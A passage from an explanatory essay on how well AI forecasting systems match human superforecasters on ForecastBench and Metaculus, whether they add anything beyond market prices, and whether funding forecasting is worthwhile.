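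Agreement doesn't prove that they were right. The main test of AI forecasting systems is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Epoch AI explains that it asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have read the answers during training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

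In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* then estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

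Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and hardly updating. Later AI systems answered different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and has promised a new round of human forecasts.

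A live contest on Metaculus avoids both problems, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but the announcement of parity looks roughly right.

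### Whether the AI systems add anything to the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench could see a recent price for each market question, so a system could do quite well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well copying would score. The scores below use the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and someone who always says 50% gets about 50.

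| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The models would have done better by repeating the market forecast they were given. Of 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests. Without that correction, two entries, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, appeared to beat the market, which is about as many as would be expected by luck alone.

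Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both pass it (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi AI's system because it had scored well, largely on the same questions, so its success could still be partly luck.

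The 527 tests also compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was harder to beat because it was ten days newer and more accurate than the one the entrants were shown. About a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard scored above the older price, although Dominus did not test how many did so by luck. Some systems could look up newer prices themselves.

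*The Financial Times* found something similar when it tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. That may not matter to a reader who just wants a good probability when a market exists. For questions without one, the score of 51.5 without prices suggests that simple models may do poorly, though the best commercial systems do much more research.

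AI systems also have trouble with some questions that matter for policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier these systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what a new law would do to crime. They have also underestimated AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so their Brier score on the question was 0.90.

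### Using AI to help or score pundits

AI can make ordinary people better forecasters. In an experiment with 991 participants by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues, people who could consult an AI assistant while forecasting were 24% to 28% more accurate than people given a weaker model that offered no predictions. Pundits could get the same help today, but it is unknown whether many do, or whether it affects what they say on air.

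The same technology could make scorecards much cheaper. A program could search transcripts for predictions, note the date and wording of each, and check later whether it came true. It could also get an AI forecast of the same event on the same day to gauge how difficult the prediction was. The forecast would have to be made then, because a model asked about an old prediction may already have access to the outcome. At $8 each, 200 forecasts would cost $1,600.

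Nobody seems to have tested such a system on working pundits and measured the effect on their forecasts or audiences. Grading the predictions is the difficult part. A language model agreed with Arb's graders on only seven of ten predictions by Asimov, and a scorecard with that many disputed verdicts would give any pundit grounds to dismiss a bad result.

### Whether accurate forecasts are useful

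Some experienced forecasters doubt that any of this is worth paying for. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is by someone who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year. The essay estimates that funders linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It says this spending has achieved almost nothing, whereas money spent on malaria nets has saved about 200,000 lives. It argues that if forecasts were valuable, donors would be paying for answers to important questions, but most of the money has gone to websites and software.

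The objection is that a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose a company gains $1 million if a product succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so it should launch when the chance of success is above 50%. A forecast that corrects its estimate from 80% to 60% is worth nothing, because the company would launch either way. One that corrects the estimate from 55% to 45% saves it an expected $100,000. Yagudin and colleagues make the same point about company prediction markets, which they advise most firms not to adopt.

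In reply, one reader said he consulted prediction markets every week. When asked for a decision the markets had changed, he said he had used their odds of nuclear war to decide when people should evacuate Lighthaven, a conference centre in California, and how many emergency bags to keep there. The essay's author found this interesting but unpersuasive. Another reader pointed out that markets at least save time for people who would otherwise research the same risk themselves. Both uses are real but small relative to $100 million.

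People can reject a forecast they asked for. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and is enthusiastic about AI forecasting systems, asked two of them for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI. His political allies are spending heavily to bring one about. The systems' estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. He may be right, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before. But he also noticed that he had rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his worldview.
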